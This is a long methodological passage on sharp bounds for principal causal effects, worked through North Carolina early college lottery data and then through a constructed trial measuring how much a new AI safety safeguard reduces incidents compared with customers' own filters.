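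That average stayed steady while the share of compliers who would otherwise have had no schooling fell from 63% to 44%. For these girls, Burde and colleagues put the effect between 0.54 and 1.77 standard deviations in 2008 and between 0.99 and 2.08 in 2015. The ranges overlap, so the effect on them may not have changed. It may also have risen a good deal, which a researcher could not have detected from the average alone.

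### Forty-four lotteries and five strata

The lottery study uses data on 4,004 North Carolina students who entered one of 44 lotteries for places at 19 early college high schools and started ninth grade between 2005 and 2010. Miratrix and colleagues analysed 3,820 of them, leaving out students without usable state records and a few who had apparently moved away. The outcome is whether a student finished ninth grade "on track", meaning on course to complete the state's graduation requirements. Some students had a better chance of winning than others, so the figures below use Hájek weights to make each arm represent the whole sample.

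| School attended in ninth grade | Winners: share | Winners: on track | Losers: share | Losers: on track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early college | 86.0% | 95% | 2.9% | 100% |
| High-quality ordinary school | 2.5% | 90% | 13.9% | 97% |
| Low-quality ordinary school | 11.5% | 84% | 83.2% | 86% |

The label "low-quality" is broad. The study sorts ordinary schools by the state's ratings, and according to a footnote, 89% of the schools in the low-quality group were rated "School of Progress". The main text, however, counts that rating as high-quality. The footnote fits the data better, because five in six of the lottery losers attended a low-quality school, and it suggests that many of these schools were middling.

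The study uses two assumptions to rule out four of the nine possible pairs of school types. Monotonicity excludes students who would attend an early college only if they lost the lottery. The assumption of irrelevant alternatives excludes students whom an offer would move between the two types of ordinary school. The argument is that an early college offer doesn't change which ordinary schools are open to a family, so it should not change which of them the family prefers. A family could break this assumption if the offer prompted it to compare schools and it then turned down the early college for a better ordinary school than it would otherwise have chosen. Feller and colleagues, who make the same assumption about preschools, admit that nobody can verify it but think such families must be rare.

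Five strata remain. In the grid below, "low-quality" and "high-quality" describe the ordinary school that a student would attend, not the student.

| | Early college if losing | High-quality school if losing | Low-quality school if losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early college if winning | Always-takers: 2.9% | High-quality compliers: 11.4% | Low-quality compliers: 71.7% |
| High-quality school if winning | None (monotonicity) | High-quality never-takers: 2.5% | None (irrelevant alternatives) |
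| Low-quality school if winning | None (monotonicity) | None (irrelevant alternatives) | Low-quality never-takers: 11.5% |

Each row adds up to a share of the winners in the previous table, and each column to a share of the losers. These totals give five independent equations, which can determine at most five unknown shares. The study therefore has to rule out four of the nine pairs, and monotonicity alone would not be enough because it rules out only two.

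### From six observed groups to two ranges

The shares in the grid come from subtraction, as in the safeguard trial. The 11.5% of winners who attend low-quality schools are never-takers. The 83.2% of losers who attend low-quality schools are a mix of these never-takers and the low-quality compliers, so the compliers make up 83.2 − 11.5 = 71.7% of students. In the same way, 13.9 − 2.5 = 11.4% of students are high-quality compliers.

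The exclusion restriction then gives the on-track rate of each kind of complier after losing. Low-quality never-takers must have the same rate, 84%, whether they win or lose. Losers at low-quality schools have a rate of 86% overall, so the compliers among them must have a rate of

(83.2 × 86% − 11.5 × 84%) / 71.7 = 86.3%

For high-quality compliers the same calculation gives

(13.9 × 97% − 2.5 × 90%) / 11.4 = 98.5%

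or 98.6% before rounding. Weighted by their shares, the two kinds of complier together have a rate of 88.0% when they lose.

When they win, they all attend early colleges, alongside the always-takers. The always-takers' rate is known from the control arm, so it can be subtracted as well:

(86.0 × 95% − 2.9 × 100%) / 83.1 = 94.8%

The unrounded data give about 95.1%. The overall complier effect is therefore about 7 percentage points.

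Subtraction cannot split the 95.1% into a separate rate for each kind of complier, because neither arm contains a group made up of only one kind attending an early college. But the outcome is yes or no, so we can work out by counting how far apart the two rates can be.

Suppose 10,000 students like those in the study all won the lottery. There would be 8,310 compliers, 7,170 low-quality and 1,140 high-quality, and about 405 of these compliers would not be on track. If all 405 were high-quality compliers, that group's on-track rate would be 64.5% and the low-quality compliers' rate would be 100%. If all 405 were low-quality compliers, their rate would be 94.4% and the high-quality compliers' rate would be 100%. Any other division of the 405 gives rates between these extremes.

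The general formulas carry out the same count. Let L and H be the shares of low-quality and high-quality compliers, and M the on-track rate of all compliers when they win. The rate for low-quality compliers is then

- at least (M × (L + H) − H) / L, or 0 if that is negative
- at most M × (L + H) / L, or 1 if that is larger

Swapping L and H gives the formulas for high-quality compliers. Subtracting each group's rate after losing the lottery turns its range of rates into a range of effects.

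| | On track if losing | On track if winning | Effect of winning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality compliers | 86.3% | 94.4% to 100% | 8.1 to 13.7 |
| High-quality compliers | 98.6% | 64.5% to 100% | −34.1 to 1.4 |

For low-quality compliers, the whole range is positive, and even the lower bound is above the overall complier effect. High-quality compliers can gain very little, because nearly all of them would be on track anyway. This is partly because staying on track in ninth grade is a modest goal for these students. They might still benefit in ways this outcome does not measure, such as through the college credits that early colleges offer.

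The students in the two groups also differ in ways other than their alternatives. Among high-quality compliers, 97% had passed the state's eighth-grade mathematics test and 35% qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, compared with 81% and 51% of low-quality compliers. The data therefore don't show that a given student would gain less from an early college if the local ordinary school improved. Feller and colleagues make the same point about Head Start, comparing the gap between their two kinds of complier to a gap between boys and girls, which describes a difference but doesn't explain it. This limitation matters less to an official deciding where to open a school, because the students and their alternatives both depend on the location.

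### How wide the ranges are, and why

The bounds are sharp, meaning that narrowing them would require more data or assumptions. Assigning all 405 off-track students to either group leaves every figure in the table of winners and losers unchanged, so the data fit both extremes equally well.

Before applying the limits of 0% and 100%, the width of each range is the share of the other kind of complier divided by the group's own share. This is 11.4 / 71.7, or 16 points, for low-quality compliers and 71.7 / 11.4, or about 630 points, for high-quality compliers, which is too wide to be informative on its own. The widths differ because the larger group makes up most of the overall rate, so its own rate must be close to it, while the smaller group's rate can be far from the overall rate without moving it much.

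The range for high-quality compliers is only 35.5 points wide because so few students were off track and the on-track rate cannot exceed 100%. The same limit narrows the range for low-quality compliers to 5.6 points. If half of all compliers had been off track, the rate for high-quality compliers could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the rate for low-quality compliers anywhere from 42% to 58%. Rare outcomes also narrow the ranges, because a rate cannot fall below 0%, and this helps trials that count serious incidents.

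A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of how many compliers were off track, but it would not narrow the ranges, because it would not show which ordinary schools they would have attended. In simulations with between 100 and 3,600 students, Miratrix and colleagues found that the average width of the bounds was unrelated to sample size. Sampling error, which does shrink as the sample grows, adds uncertainty beyond that width.

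The two effects are also tied together, because their weighted average has to equal the overall complier effect:

71.7 × (low-quality effect) + 11.4 × (high-quality effect) = 83.1 × 7.1

The possible pairs of effects form a line from (8.1, 1.4) to (13.7, −34.1), where the first number is the effect on low-quality compliers and the second is the effect on high-quality compliers. For each extra point in the first effect, the second is 6.3 points lower. If early colleges benefit the low-quality group by 13 points, they must seriously harm the high-quality group. If the effect on the high-quality group is zero, the effect on the low-quality group is a little over 8 points. Miratrix and colleagues suggest that a pair close to this one is the most plausible, since it is hard to see why an early college would throw a third of strong students off course. This is a judgement about schools, which they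 keep separate from the bounds.

### Narrowing the ranges by slicing

Information recorded before the lottery can narrow the ranges without any new assumption about behaviour. Suppose 300 of the 405 off-track students came from middle schools whose pupils never go on to a high-quality high school. Those 300 would have to be low-quality compliers, so at most 105 of the off-track students could be high-quality compliers. The lowest possible on-track rate for high-quality compliers would then rise from 64.5% to 90.8%.

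Miratrix and colleagues turn this idea into a general procedure. They divide the sample into slices and calculate shares, rates and bounds separately within each. They then average the bounds across slices, separately for low-quality and high-quality compliers, weighting each slice by the number of compliers of that kind in it.

The procedure works because it weights each group's range by how many of the relevant compliers the group contains. When the study divided students into quarters by middle school, high-quality compliers made up 2% or less of the students in three of the quarters. In the remaining quarter, 55% of students were high-quality compliers and 31% were low-quality compliers. That quarter contained 94% of all the high-quality compliers but only 11% of the low-quality ones. The range for high-quality compliers was very wide in the other three quarters, but this barely affected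 their average because so few of them were there. The range for low-quality compliers was widest in the quarter that contained few of them.

Miratrix and colleagues simulated students with three traits to see which characteristics are worth collecting. The first trait determined which type of ordinary school a student would attend, the second was the student's inclination to go to an early college, and the third was ability. The researchers split the sample into quarters by measures of each trait that varied in accuracy.

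Slicing by a predictor of the type of ordinary school narrowed the ranges most, because a good predictor puts the two kinds of complier into different slices. Slicing by ability also helped, mainly in slices where nearly everyone succeeded or nearly everyone failed, because the limits of 0% and 100% cut down the ranges there. Combining the two kinds of predictor gave the narrowest ranges because they work in different ways.

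Predicting who would comply at all made almost no difference to the bounds, however accurate the prediction. The calculation can already subtract always-takers and never-takers exactly, and knowing who they are doesn't show how the compliers divide between the two kinds. In a second simulation a very accurate predictor of compliance did help, but only because one of the groups it defined happened to contain many compliers of one kind and none of the other. For a developer planning a trial, recording what predicts whether a customer without the safeguard would run its own filter is more useful for these bounds than recording what predicts whether a customer will keep the safeguard on.

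Slicing very finely can make the estimated ranges too narrow, by up to 8% on average with 30 slices in one simulation. For a few thousand students, 12 slices or somewhat more worked well.

The study itself used two characteristics to form its 12 slices. It divided students into quarters by middle school, then divided each quarter into thirds by eighth-grade mathematics score. The last column of the table adds sampling error, which the study estimated with the bootstrap, a method that repeatedly resamples the data.

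| Group and slicing | Range of effects, in points | Range with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality compliers: no slicing | 8.1 to 13.7 | 5.7 to 15.3 |
| Low-quality compliers: mathematics score | 7.9 to 11.7 | 6.1 to 13.8 |
| Low-quality compliers: middle school | 7.5 to 10.8 | 5.3 to 12.8 |
| Low-quality compliers: both, 12 slices | 7.4 to 9.7 | 5.4 to 12.1 |
| High-quality compliers: no slicing | −34.1 to 1.4 | −43.4 to 3.8 |
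| High-quality compliers: mathematics score | −22.1 to 2.0 | −28.9 to 4.9 |
| High-quality compliers: middle school | −13.5 to 2.4 | −19.0 to 4.5 |
| High-quality compliers: both, 12 slices | −8.4 to 2.5 | −13.2 to 5.1 |

With 12 slices, the range for high-quality compliers is 69% narrower than without slicing, and the range for low-quality compliers is 60% narrower. The range for the high-quality group no longer includes a disastrous effect and now runs from moderate harm to a small gain.

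In the table, slicing moves the lower end for low-quality compliers from 8.1 down to 7.4, and the upper end for high-quality compliers from 1.4 up to 2.5. Slicing could only narrow the ranges if the estimated shares and rates stayed the same, but it changes them slightly. With 12 slices, for example, the estimated on-track rate of high-quality compliers after losing the lottery is 97.5% instead of 98.6%, which leaves them a little more room to gain.

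Even allowing for sampling error, the ranges for the two groups do not overlap, and Miratrix and colleagues take this as good evidence that low-quality compliers gain more. The gap between the ranges is small, from 5.1 to 5.4. But the conclusion does not depend on slicing, since the ranges are also separate without it, with a gap from 3.8 to 5.7. Slicing mainly helped to establish how large the effects might be.

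The middle-school slices may make the ranges look narrower than they should. The study scored each middle school by the percentage of its students in the sample who went on to a high-quality high school. By that description, a student's own choice after the lottery counts towards the score, so the slices aren't based strictly on characteristics from before the lottery. If a middle school had only one or two students in the sample, its score would partly sort them by whether they themselves went to a high-quality high school, and the slices would seem to separate the two kinds of complier better than they really could. Miratrix and colleagues recommend splitting the sample to prevent this dependence when researchers build predictive scores, but they don't report doing so for the middle schools. A developer could avoid the problem by slicing on its own records from before the trial, such as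 whether a customer was already running a filter.

Jonzon, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Adding covariates to bounds*, prove that if the bounds are valid in every slice, their average over the whole sample is valid too. Whether the average is also sharp depends on the analyst's other assumptions. Suppose an analyst assumes that the effect is the same in every slice, and the bounds are 2 to 10 points in one slice and 6 to 14 in another of equal size. Averaging gives 4 to 12, but a common effect must lie in both ranges, so between 6 and 10. The averaged bounds are still valid but wider than necessary. Jonzon and colleagues found no simple general test for when this happens, and they advise researchers to state their assumptions whenever they call such bounds sharp. The lottery study assumes nothing about how effects vary between slices, so averaging should lose less information there.

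### Related bounds

The lottery bounds belong to a family developed mostly for a different problem, in which outcomes exist only for some people. Junni Zhang and Donald Rubin derived such bounds in 2003 for truncation by death, where a patient who dies has no later quality of life to measure.

The best-known version in economics concerns wages. David Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, studied a randomised evaluation of Job Corps, an American residential training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. Only people with jobs have wages, and the programme itself changed who had a job, so comparing employed people across the arms would compare different kinds of people. Lee therefore bounds the effect for those who would be employed with or without the programme, which is a principal stratum. When the programme raises employment, the procedure runs as follows:

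1. Compare the employment rates in the two arms. The surplus in the programme arm shows what fraction of its workers have jobs only because of the programme.
2. Remove that fraction from the top of the programme arm's wages. The average of the rest is the lowest possible average for those who would have worked anyway.
3. Remove the same fraction from the bottom instead, to find the highest possible average.
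4. Subtract the average wage of the employed controls from each figure.

This is the same as giving all 405 off-track students to one group and then to the other, but for an outcome that can take many values. Ninety weeks after the lottery, Lee put the effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%. The range was this narrow because there was almost nothing to trim, even though about 54% of people had no wage to observe. After four years, the range was −3.7% to 11.2%, allowing for sampling error. An older method, which assumes nothing about who finds work and fills in the missing wages with the most extreme possible values, gave −75% to 80%. Most of the improvement comes from an assumption much like monotonicity, that the programme does not push some people into work and others out of it.

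In 2008 Leonardo Grilli and Fabrizia Mealli applied bounds on principal strata to observational data on university courses and job opportunities. In 2013 Dustin Long and Michael Hudgens worked out conditions under which background characteristics narrow such bounds. Miratrix and colleagues describe their own contribution as practical advice on choosing and combining these characteristics.

Burde and colleagues combine the lottery study's strata with Lee's trimming, so that the bounds also work for test scores and other continuous outcomes, and they prove that the resulting bounds are sharp. *Sharp bounds for population and principal effects under latent sequential ignorability* (2026), which extends the approach to treatments given in sequence, notes that matching the full distribution of a continuous outcome can give narrower bounds than using only its average and its highest and lowest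 possible values. For a yes-or-no outcome, both methods give the same bounds because the average already determines the distribution.

The method becomes hard to defend when people have many alternatives. With four options there are sixteen possible pairs and only seven independent equations, so an analyst would have to rule out nine pairs to determine the shares. Burde and colleagues warn that these restrictions may become untenable, and recommend the method for cases with one dominant alternative. A developer whose customers use half a dozen rival filters would have to treat them all as one condition, so the bounds would describe the new safeguard's effect relative to a mixture of good and bad filters.

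## The lottery bounds applied to a safeguard trial, with Hájek weights

To apply the lottery bounds to the constructed trial, we treat the new safeguard as the early college, a deployment's own filter as a high-quality ordinary school, and running nothing extra as a low-quality one. There are again two kinds of complier. Own-filter compliers would otherwise run their own filter, and unprotected compliers would otherwise run nothing extra.

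The lottery study's assumptions carry over too. The irrelevant-alternatives assumption now means that assignment never moves a deployment between its own filter and nothing extra. Nearly every student in the lottery study was on track, whereas few deployments have a serious incident. The arithmetic is the same, but the rarity of incidents changes how much a developer can gain from slicing.

### Why the arms need weights

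The constructed figures so far were already weighted for unequal chances of assignment. A developer has good reason to protect most of its riskiest customers even during a trial. In this example, it assigns the safeguard to each of 8,000 ordinary deployments with probability 0.5 and to each of 2,000 high-risk deployments with probability 0.9. It expects 4,000 ordinary controls but only 200 high-risk ones, so high-risk deployments make up 20% of the trial but less than 5% of the expected control arm.

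That would not matter if both classes obtained the safeguard at the same rate, but high-risk deployments obtain it more often. Among the controls, 200 of the 4,000 ordinary deployments obtain it (5%), as do 60 of the 200 high-risk ones (30%). The raw leakage rate is 260 / 4,200, or 6.2%. This rate is correct for the controls, but the developer wants to know what share of all 10,000 deployments would obtain the safeguard if assigned to the control arm.

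To find out, the analyst weights each control by the inverse of its chance of being a control. An ordinary control has a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, since it stands for itself and one similar deployment in the assigned arm. A high-risk control has a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10. The weighted leakage rate is

(200 × 2 + 60 × 10) / (4,000 × 2 + 200 × 10) = 1,000 / 10,000 = 10%

which is the figure in the original table. An analyst who used the raw rate would miss more than a third of the always-takers. The assigned arm needs the same treatment, with weights of 2 for ordinary deployments and 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 for high-risk ones.

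The lottery study needed weights for a similar reason. *Identifying and Estimating Principal Causal Effects in Multi-site Trials* (Yuan, Feller and Miratrix, 2018) uses the same weighting on the same lotteries, and explains that some lotteries were more selective than others and that some gave certain students better odds for reasons of equity. Weighting barely changed the leakage rate there. Of the 1,591 students without an offer, 43 attended an early college, which is 2.7% unweighted and 2.9% weighted. The weights matter far more in the safeguard trial, because the deployments most likely to leak are also the least likely to be controls.

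Weighting reduces precision. In every control-arm estimate, 200 of the 4,200 controls now carry a fifth of the weight, so the control arm is only about as informative as 2,800 equally weighted deployments. Lowering high-risk deployments' chance of being assigned the safeguard from 0.9 to 0.8 would raise that number to about 3,800, but another 200 high-risk deployments would go without the safeguard during the trial.

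### Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek

The calculation above divided by 10,000, which is both the number of deployments in the trial and the total weight of the controls. These totals agree only if the developer draws exactly as many controls of each class as it expected. If it makes a separate random draw for each deployment, the number of controls in each class will vary.

Take an unlucky trial with 230 high-risk controls instead of 200, of which 69 leak. That is still 30% of them, and nothing has changed among the ordinary controls. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, divides by the known number of deployments:

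(200 × 2 + 69 × 10) / 10,000 = 10.9%

The Hájek estimator, named after the Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek, divides by the total weight of the controls actually drawn:

(200 × 2 + 69 × 10) / (4,000 × 2 + 230 × 10) = 1,090 / 10,300 = 10.6%

The difference in leakage is small. The more serious problem is that the Horvitz–Thompson share of controls that did not run the safeguard is 92.1%, so this share and the leakage add up to 103%. The Hájek shares are 10.6% and 89.4%, and always sum to 100%. This matters for the bounds because the stratum shares come from subtracting one arm's shares from the other's, and with Horvitz–Thompson the five strata would also sum to 103% of the deployments.

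Horvitz–Thompson has the advantage of being exactly right on average over all the draws the developer might have made, while Hájek has a slight bias that disappears as the sample grows. For shares and rates, this bias is usually worth accepting because Hájek estimates vary less from draw to draw. Miratrix and colleagues use Hájek weights throughout.

Neither estimator recovers the 10% here, because both give each high-risk control a weight of 10 even though more of them were drawn than expected. The developer knows every deployment's risk class, so it can correct the weights. It drew 230 of the 2,000 high-risk deployments as controls, so each should have a weight of 2,000 / 230, or 8.7. The 69 that leaked then count as 600, and the leakage rate is again 10.0%. With these weights the total is always 10,000, so the two estimators give the same result.

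Bugni, Gao and colleagues (2024) provide some formal support for this in *Identification and Inference on Treatment Effects under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization and Imperfect Compliance*. They study trials that sort participants into strata, such as the two risk classes, and balance assignment within each stratum, while some participants cross over. They prove that bounds based on the observed frequency of assignment in each stratum are at least as precise as bounds based on the intended probability. Their bounds are for the average effect on everybody, not for separate kinds of complier.

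In one of their simulations, with 500 participants, independent assignment and outcomes between 0 and 1, the 95% confidence interval had an average length of 0.211 using observed frequencies and 0.309 using intended probabilities. The shorter interval also rejected a value 10% below the true lower bound more often, in 59% of simulated trials compared with 23% for the longer one. When the simulated trials fixed the number assigned in each stratum in advance, both methods gave intervals of the same length.

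Their alternative divides by the number of participants, as Horvitz–Thompson does, so the gain over Hájek weights would probably be smaller. The best choice also depends on the estimand. For the average effect on those who take the treatment, Bugni and colleagues recommend a mixture of intended and observed probabilities, although the mixture hardly changed the length of the interval in their simulations.

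### The incident rate within each cell

The analyst also has to weight the incident rates. For each combination of arm and condition, which statisticians call a cell, the weighted rate is

total weight of the cell's deployments with an incident / total weight of all the cell's deployments

Returning to the expected draw, suppose that 10 of the 200 ordinary controls that obtained the safeguard had an incident, as did 7 of the 60 high-risk ones. The weighted rate is

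(10 × 2 + 7 × 10) / (200 × 2 + 60 × 10) = 90 / 1,000 = 9%

whereas the raw rate, 17 / 260, is only 6.5%.

The denominator has to be the weight of the cell, 1,000, not that of the whole control arm, 10,000. The formula in the 2017 preprint by Miratrix and colleagues sums over the whole arm in both the numerator and the denominator, which would give all three groups of controls the same incident rate, 9.05%. Correcting only the numerator would give 0.9% for the controls that obtained the safeguard. The error looks like a slip in the notation, since the preprint's results show different on-track rates in different cells. Anyone writing code from the preprint should compare the formula with the 2018 journal version by Miratrix and colleagues, and divide by the cell's own weight either way.

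### The ranges for the two kinds of complier

The subtraction works on the weighted table as it did for the lotteries. Never-takers with their own filter make up 5% of deployments, and never-takers with nothing extra make up 15%. Subtracting them from the control arm's shares leaves 25 − 5 = 20% as own-filter compliers and 65 − 15 = 50% as unprotected compliers.

The incident rates without the safeguard follow from the control arm, after removing the never-takers:

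- own-filter compliers: (25 × 4% − 5 × 6%) / 20 = 3.5%
- unprotected compliers: (65 × 11% − 15 × 8%) / 50 = 11.9%

When the developer assigns the safeguard to both kinds of complier, their joint incident rate is the 4.43% already calculated, or 310 incidents among 7,000 compliers. The trial does not show how the 310 divide between the 2,000 own-filter compliers and the 5,000 unprotected ones. Yuan and colleagues describe the same problem in the lotteries as one equation with two unknowns.

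If all 310 incidents belong to the unprotected compliers, their rate is 6.2% and the own-filter compliers' rate is 0%. If all 310 belong to the own-filter compliers, their rate is 15.5% and the unprotected compliers' rate is 0%.

| Constructed data | Share of deployments | Incident rate without the safeguard | Incident rate with it | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected compliers | 50% | 11.9% | 0% to 6.2% | −11.9 to −5.7 |
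| Own-filter compliers | 20% | 3.5% | 0% to 15.5% | −3.5 to +12.0 |

In the first row, the safeguard cuts the unprotected compliers' incident rate by at least 5.7 points, or nearly half, no matter how the 310 incidents are divided. The developer can conclude this without knowing anything about how well the customers' own filters work.

The second row does not settle whether the new safeguard is better than customers' own filters, which a developer would want to know before urging customers to replace them. The new safeguard might prevent every incident these customers would otherwise have, or it might more than quadruple the number. The worst case is hard to believe, because it requires that 5,000 previously unprotected deployments have no incidents while those that gave up a filter have 310. But the data exclude neither that case nor less extreme ones in which the new safeguard is somewhat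 worse than these customers' old filters.

As with the lotteries, each effect limits the other. If the new safeguard is exactly as good as the customers' own filters, the own-filter compliers have 70 of the incidents and the unprotected compliers have 240, so the effect on the unprotected compliers is −7.1 points. For each point of harm to the own-filter compliers, the benefit to the unprotected compliers is 0.4 points larger. A developer with outside evidence about the customers' filters, such as an offline test of those filters and the new safeguard, can use this relationship to judge which part of the range is credible.

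The ranges do not overlap, so the unprotected compliers gain more in percentage points, partly because they had more incidents to prevent. The own-filter compliers' incident rate could fall by at most 3.5 points, which would eliminate their incidents altogether. The same kind of limit kept the high-quality compliers in the lottery study from gaining much.

### What rare harms do to slicing

A range of −3.5 to +12.0 is too wide for most decisions. Slicing cut the widths by more than half in the lottery study, and the developer can try it too, using its records from before the trial. For example, it could put deployments that already ran a filter in one slice and the rest in another. The table shows how the compliers might divide, as shares of all the deployments in the trial.

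| Constructed data | Own-filter compliers | Unprotected compliers | Incidents among compliers when assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice 1: filter before the trial | 19% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Slice 2: no filter before the trial | 1% | 48% | 2.4% |
| Both slices | 20% | 50% | 3.1% |

Slice 1 contains 1,900 own-filter compliers, 200 unprotected compliers and 70 incidents. Either group is large enough to account for all 70, so this slice adds no information about how the incidents divide between the groups. Slice 2 contains 240 incidents but only 100 own-filter compliers, who can account for at most 100 of them, so at least 140 must belong to unprotected compliers.

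Summed over the slices, the bounds are 0 to 170 incidents for the own-filter compliers and 140 to 310 for the unprotected compliers. The incident rate is therefore at most 8.5% among own-filter compliers and at least 2.8% among unprotected compliers.

| Constructed data | Effect without slicing, in points | Effect with two slices, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected compliers | −11.9 to −5.7 | −9.1 to −5.7 |
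| Own-filter compliers | −3.5 to +12.0 | −3.5 to +5.0 |

Both ranges are 45% narrower, but each has moved at only one end. To see why, let I be the number of incidents among a slice's compliers when assigned the safeguard, O the number of own-filter compliers and U the number of unprotected ones. The number of incidents that can belong to own-filter compliers runs

from max(0, I − U) to min(I, O)

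When I is smaller than both O and U, this range is 0 to I. If that is true in every slice, the slices' ranges add up to the original range, so slicing does not narrow it. A slice helps only if the share of its compliers that have an incident exceeds the share that belong to the scarcer kind of complier. Slice 2 meets this condition, since its incident rate is 4.9% and own-filter compliers are 2.0% of its compliers. Slice 1 does not, since its incident rate is 3.3% and unprotected compliers are 9.5% of its compliers.

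This condition is hard to meet when incidents are rare. Feller, Furey and colleagues point out in their workshop slides, *Using covariates to sharpen bounds*, that outcomes near 0% or 100% make useful bounds more likely. Rare incidents therefore help even before any slicing, but they leave less room for slicing to tighten the bounds.

Their slides also show that slicing tightens the bounds much more easily when the outcome is common. In an invented population of 60 people, 35 have the good outcome and 24 belong to the smaller of two groups. Without slicing, that group's success rate could be as low as zero. Dividing the population into four slices by a predictor of the outcome raises the minimum to 21%, even though every slice has the same proportions of the two groups.

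A predictor of incidents would tighten the safeguard trial's bounds much less. If the mix of compliers were the same in every slice, own-filter compliers would be 29% of each, so slicing would help only where more than 29% of compliers had an incident, and the overall rate is 4.4%. Even a predictor that placed half of all incidents in a slice with 5% of the compliers would lower the upper bound for own-filter compliers only from +12.0 to +9.25. Miratrix and colleagues found a milder version of this in an early simulation, where a weaker predictor of the outcome brought almost no benefit. For rare harms, the developer should focus on predicting which customers would run their own filter.

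We can check how good such a prediction is on the controls that do not run the new safeguard, because we can see whether they run their own filter or nothing extra. Miratrix and colleagues suggest fitting a logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to a predictor, and measuring how much it improves on a model with no predictor. They did this for their simulated data so that other researchers could compare their own predictors with the simulated ones.

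The prediction has to be very good, because the 100 own-filter compliers in slice 2 are the only reason the analyst can't rule out that the new safeguard is worse than the filters it replaced. If they had all been in slice 1, the range for own-filter compliers would have been −3.5 to 0. Every 20 of them in slice 2 raise the upper end by a point. Their number is also uncertain, because the analyst estimates it from the difference between two small percentages. An error of a quarter of a percentage point in that difference would move the upper end by 1.25 points.

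When harms are rarer still, slicing no longer narrows the ranges at all. Suppose every incident rate in the constructed trial were divided by ten, as might happen if the developer counted only the most serious incidents. Slice 2 would then have 24 incidents and 100 own-filter compliers, who could account for all of them. With or without slicing, the ranges would be −1.19 to −0.57 points for unprotected compliers and −0.35 to +1.20 for own-filter compliers. These ranges are small in points because the incident rates are small, and the own-filter compliers could still have anything from no incidents to more than four times as many as before. To narrow the range, the developer would need a slice in which own-filter compliers were less common than these very rare incidents.

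A developer in this position could use a more common outcome, such as harmful responses of any severity, for which the slices would help. How much the developer could learn about the most serious incidents from the resulting bounds would depend on how closely the two outcomes are related.

### Adding sampling error

All these ranges assume that the shares and rates are known exactly. In a real trial the analyst would have to add sampling error, and Miratrix and colleagues do so with a case-resampling bootstrap. Applied to the safeguard trial, it works like this:

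1. Draw 10,000 deployments at random from the trial's data, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Each keeps its arm, condition, outcome, slice and weight.
2. Recalculate everything from the new data, including the total weights, the shares in each slice and both ends of each range.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends.

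When recalculating a sliced range, the analyst should calculate each complier share by adding up the slices, not take it from the unsliced data. The two can differ slightly in a sample, and only the summed share ensures that the slices' weights sum to one. Chance can make an estimated share negative, especially for a group as small as the own-filter compliers in slice 2. Miratrix and colleagues generally set such a share to zero.

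The percentiles in the last step leave out 5% on each side, which would normally give a 90% confidence interval, but here they give 95% because the bounds already have some width. If the true effect on unprotected compliers is −5.7, at the upper end of the range, the adjusted range can miss it by stopping too low. It could also miss by starting too high, but only if the estimate of the lower end were wrong by about 6 points, which is very unlikely in a trial of this size. The same holds in reverse if the true effect is at the lower end. Because only one kind of error is realistic at a time, each side can leave out the full 5%.

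The resulting interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect. A developer that wants a 95% chance of containing the entire range between the bounds needs a wider interval.

This adjustment is necessary. In simulations modelled on the lottery data, ranges with the adjustment contained the true effects 97% of the time, but without it the range for low-quality compliers contained the true effect only half the time. Miratrix and colleagues had deliberately placed the true effects near the ends of the ranges, where a small error in the estimated end is enough to miss them.

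For the constructed trial, standard formulas roughly approximate what the bootstrap would find. The ends of the unsliced ranges have standard errors of about 1 to 2 points. Allowing for sampling error widens the range for unprotected compliers to about −13.5 to −3.8, and the range for own-filter compliers to about −5.1 to +15.3. These figures are based on the assumption that high-risk deployments are no more variable than ordinary ones, so the real error would probably be somewhat larger.

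The safeguard still clearly helps unprotected compliers, but the two ranges now overlap. The ends that face each other, −5.7 and −3.5, belong to the same division of the incidents, so the analyst should calculate the gap between them in each bootstrap sample rather than compare the ranges by eye. The gap is 2.2 points with a standard error of about 1.5, so this trial would not establish that unprotected compliers gain more. The two slices do not widen the gap, since neither end moved, but a larger trial would estimate it more precisely.

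### When the bootstrap misleads

The argument for the 5th and 95th percentiles depends on the range being wide compared with its sampling error. If good slices made the range very narrow, the interval could miss the truth on either side. If the range shrank to a single point, the interval's coverage would be only 90%. This matters in practice because the developer hopes for a narrow range.

Bugni and colleagues avoid the problem with a type of interval that Jörg Stoye proposed in 2009, which extends each end of the estimated range by an amount that depends on the range's estimated width. For a wide range, the extension is about 1.64 standard errors, as with the percentiles above, and it approaches the usual 1.96 as the range shrinks to a point. They prove that in large samples the coverage is right across a broad class of cases, including narrow ranges. Their proof covers bounds on the average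 effect for everyone, so an analyst would have to check that its conditions also hold for the lottery bounds.

One condition could fail because the lottery bounds contain a minimum and a maximum. Near the point where either switches from one limit to another, the estimated end of the range is not approximately normally distributed, and the ordinary bootstrap can misstate its error. In slice 2 this would happen if the numbers of own-filter compliers and incidents were about equal, but they are far apart in the example, at 100 and 240.

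The bootstrap also understates uncertainty when everyone in a cell has the same outcome. In the lottery study, all 43 students who attended an early college without an offer were on track, so every bootstrap sample has a rate of 100% for this group. This hardly matters for the lotteries, where such students are only about 3% of the total. But in a safeguard trial with very rare incidents, several cells might contain no incidents, and the ranges would then look more certain than they are.

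Organisations with many installations raise a different problem. Suppose the developer assigns all of an organisation's installations together. They are likely to have similar incident rates, so ten installations in one organisation are less informative than ten in separate organisations. If each organisation has m installations and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the variance of an average is larger by a factor of

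1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten installations per cluster and a within-cluster correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so standard errors are 38% larger than they would be if the installations were independent. The correlation may be much higher for whether installations run the safeguard. If head office decides whether to keep it, all ten will have the same status and should count as one observation in estimating the stratum shares.

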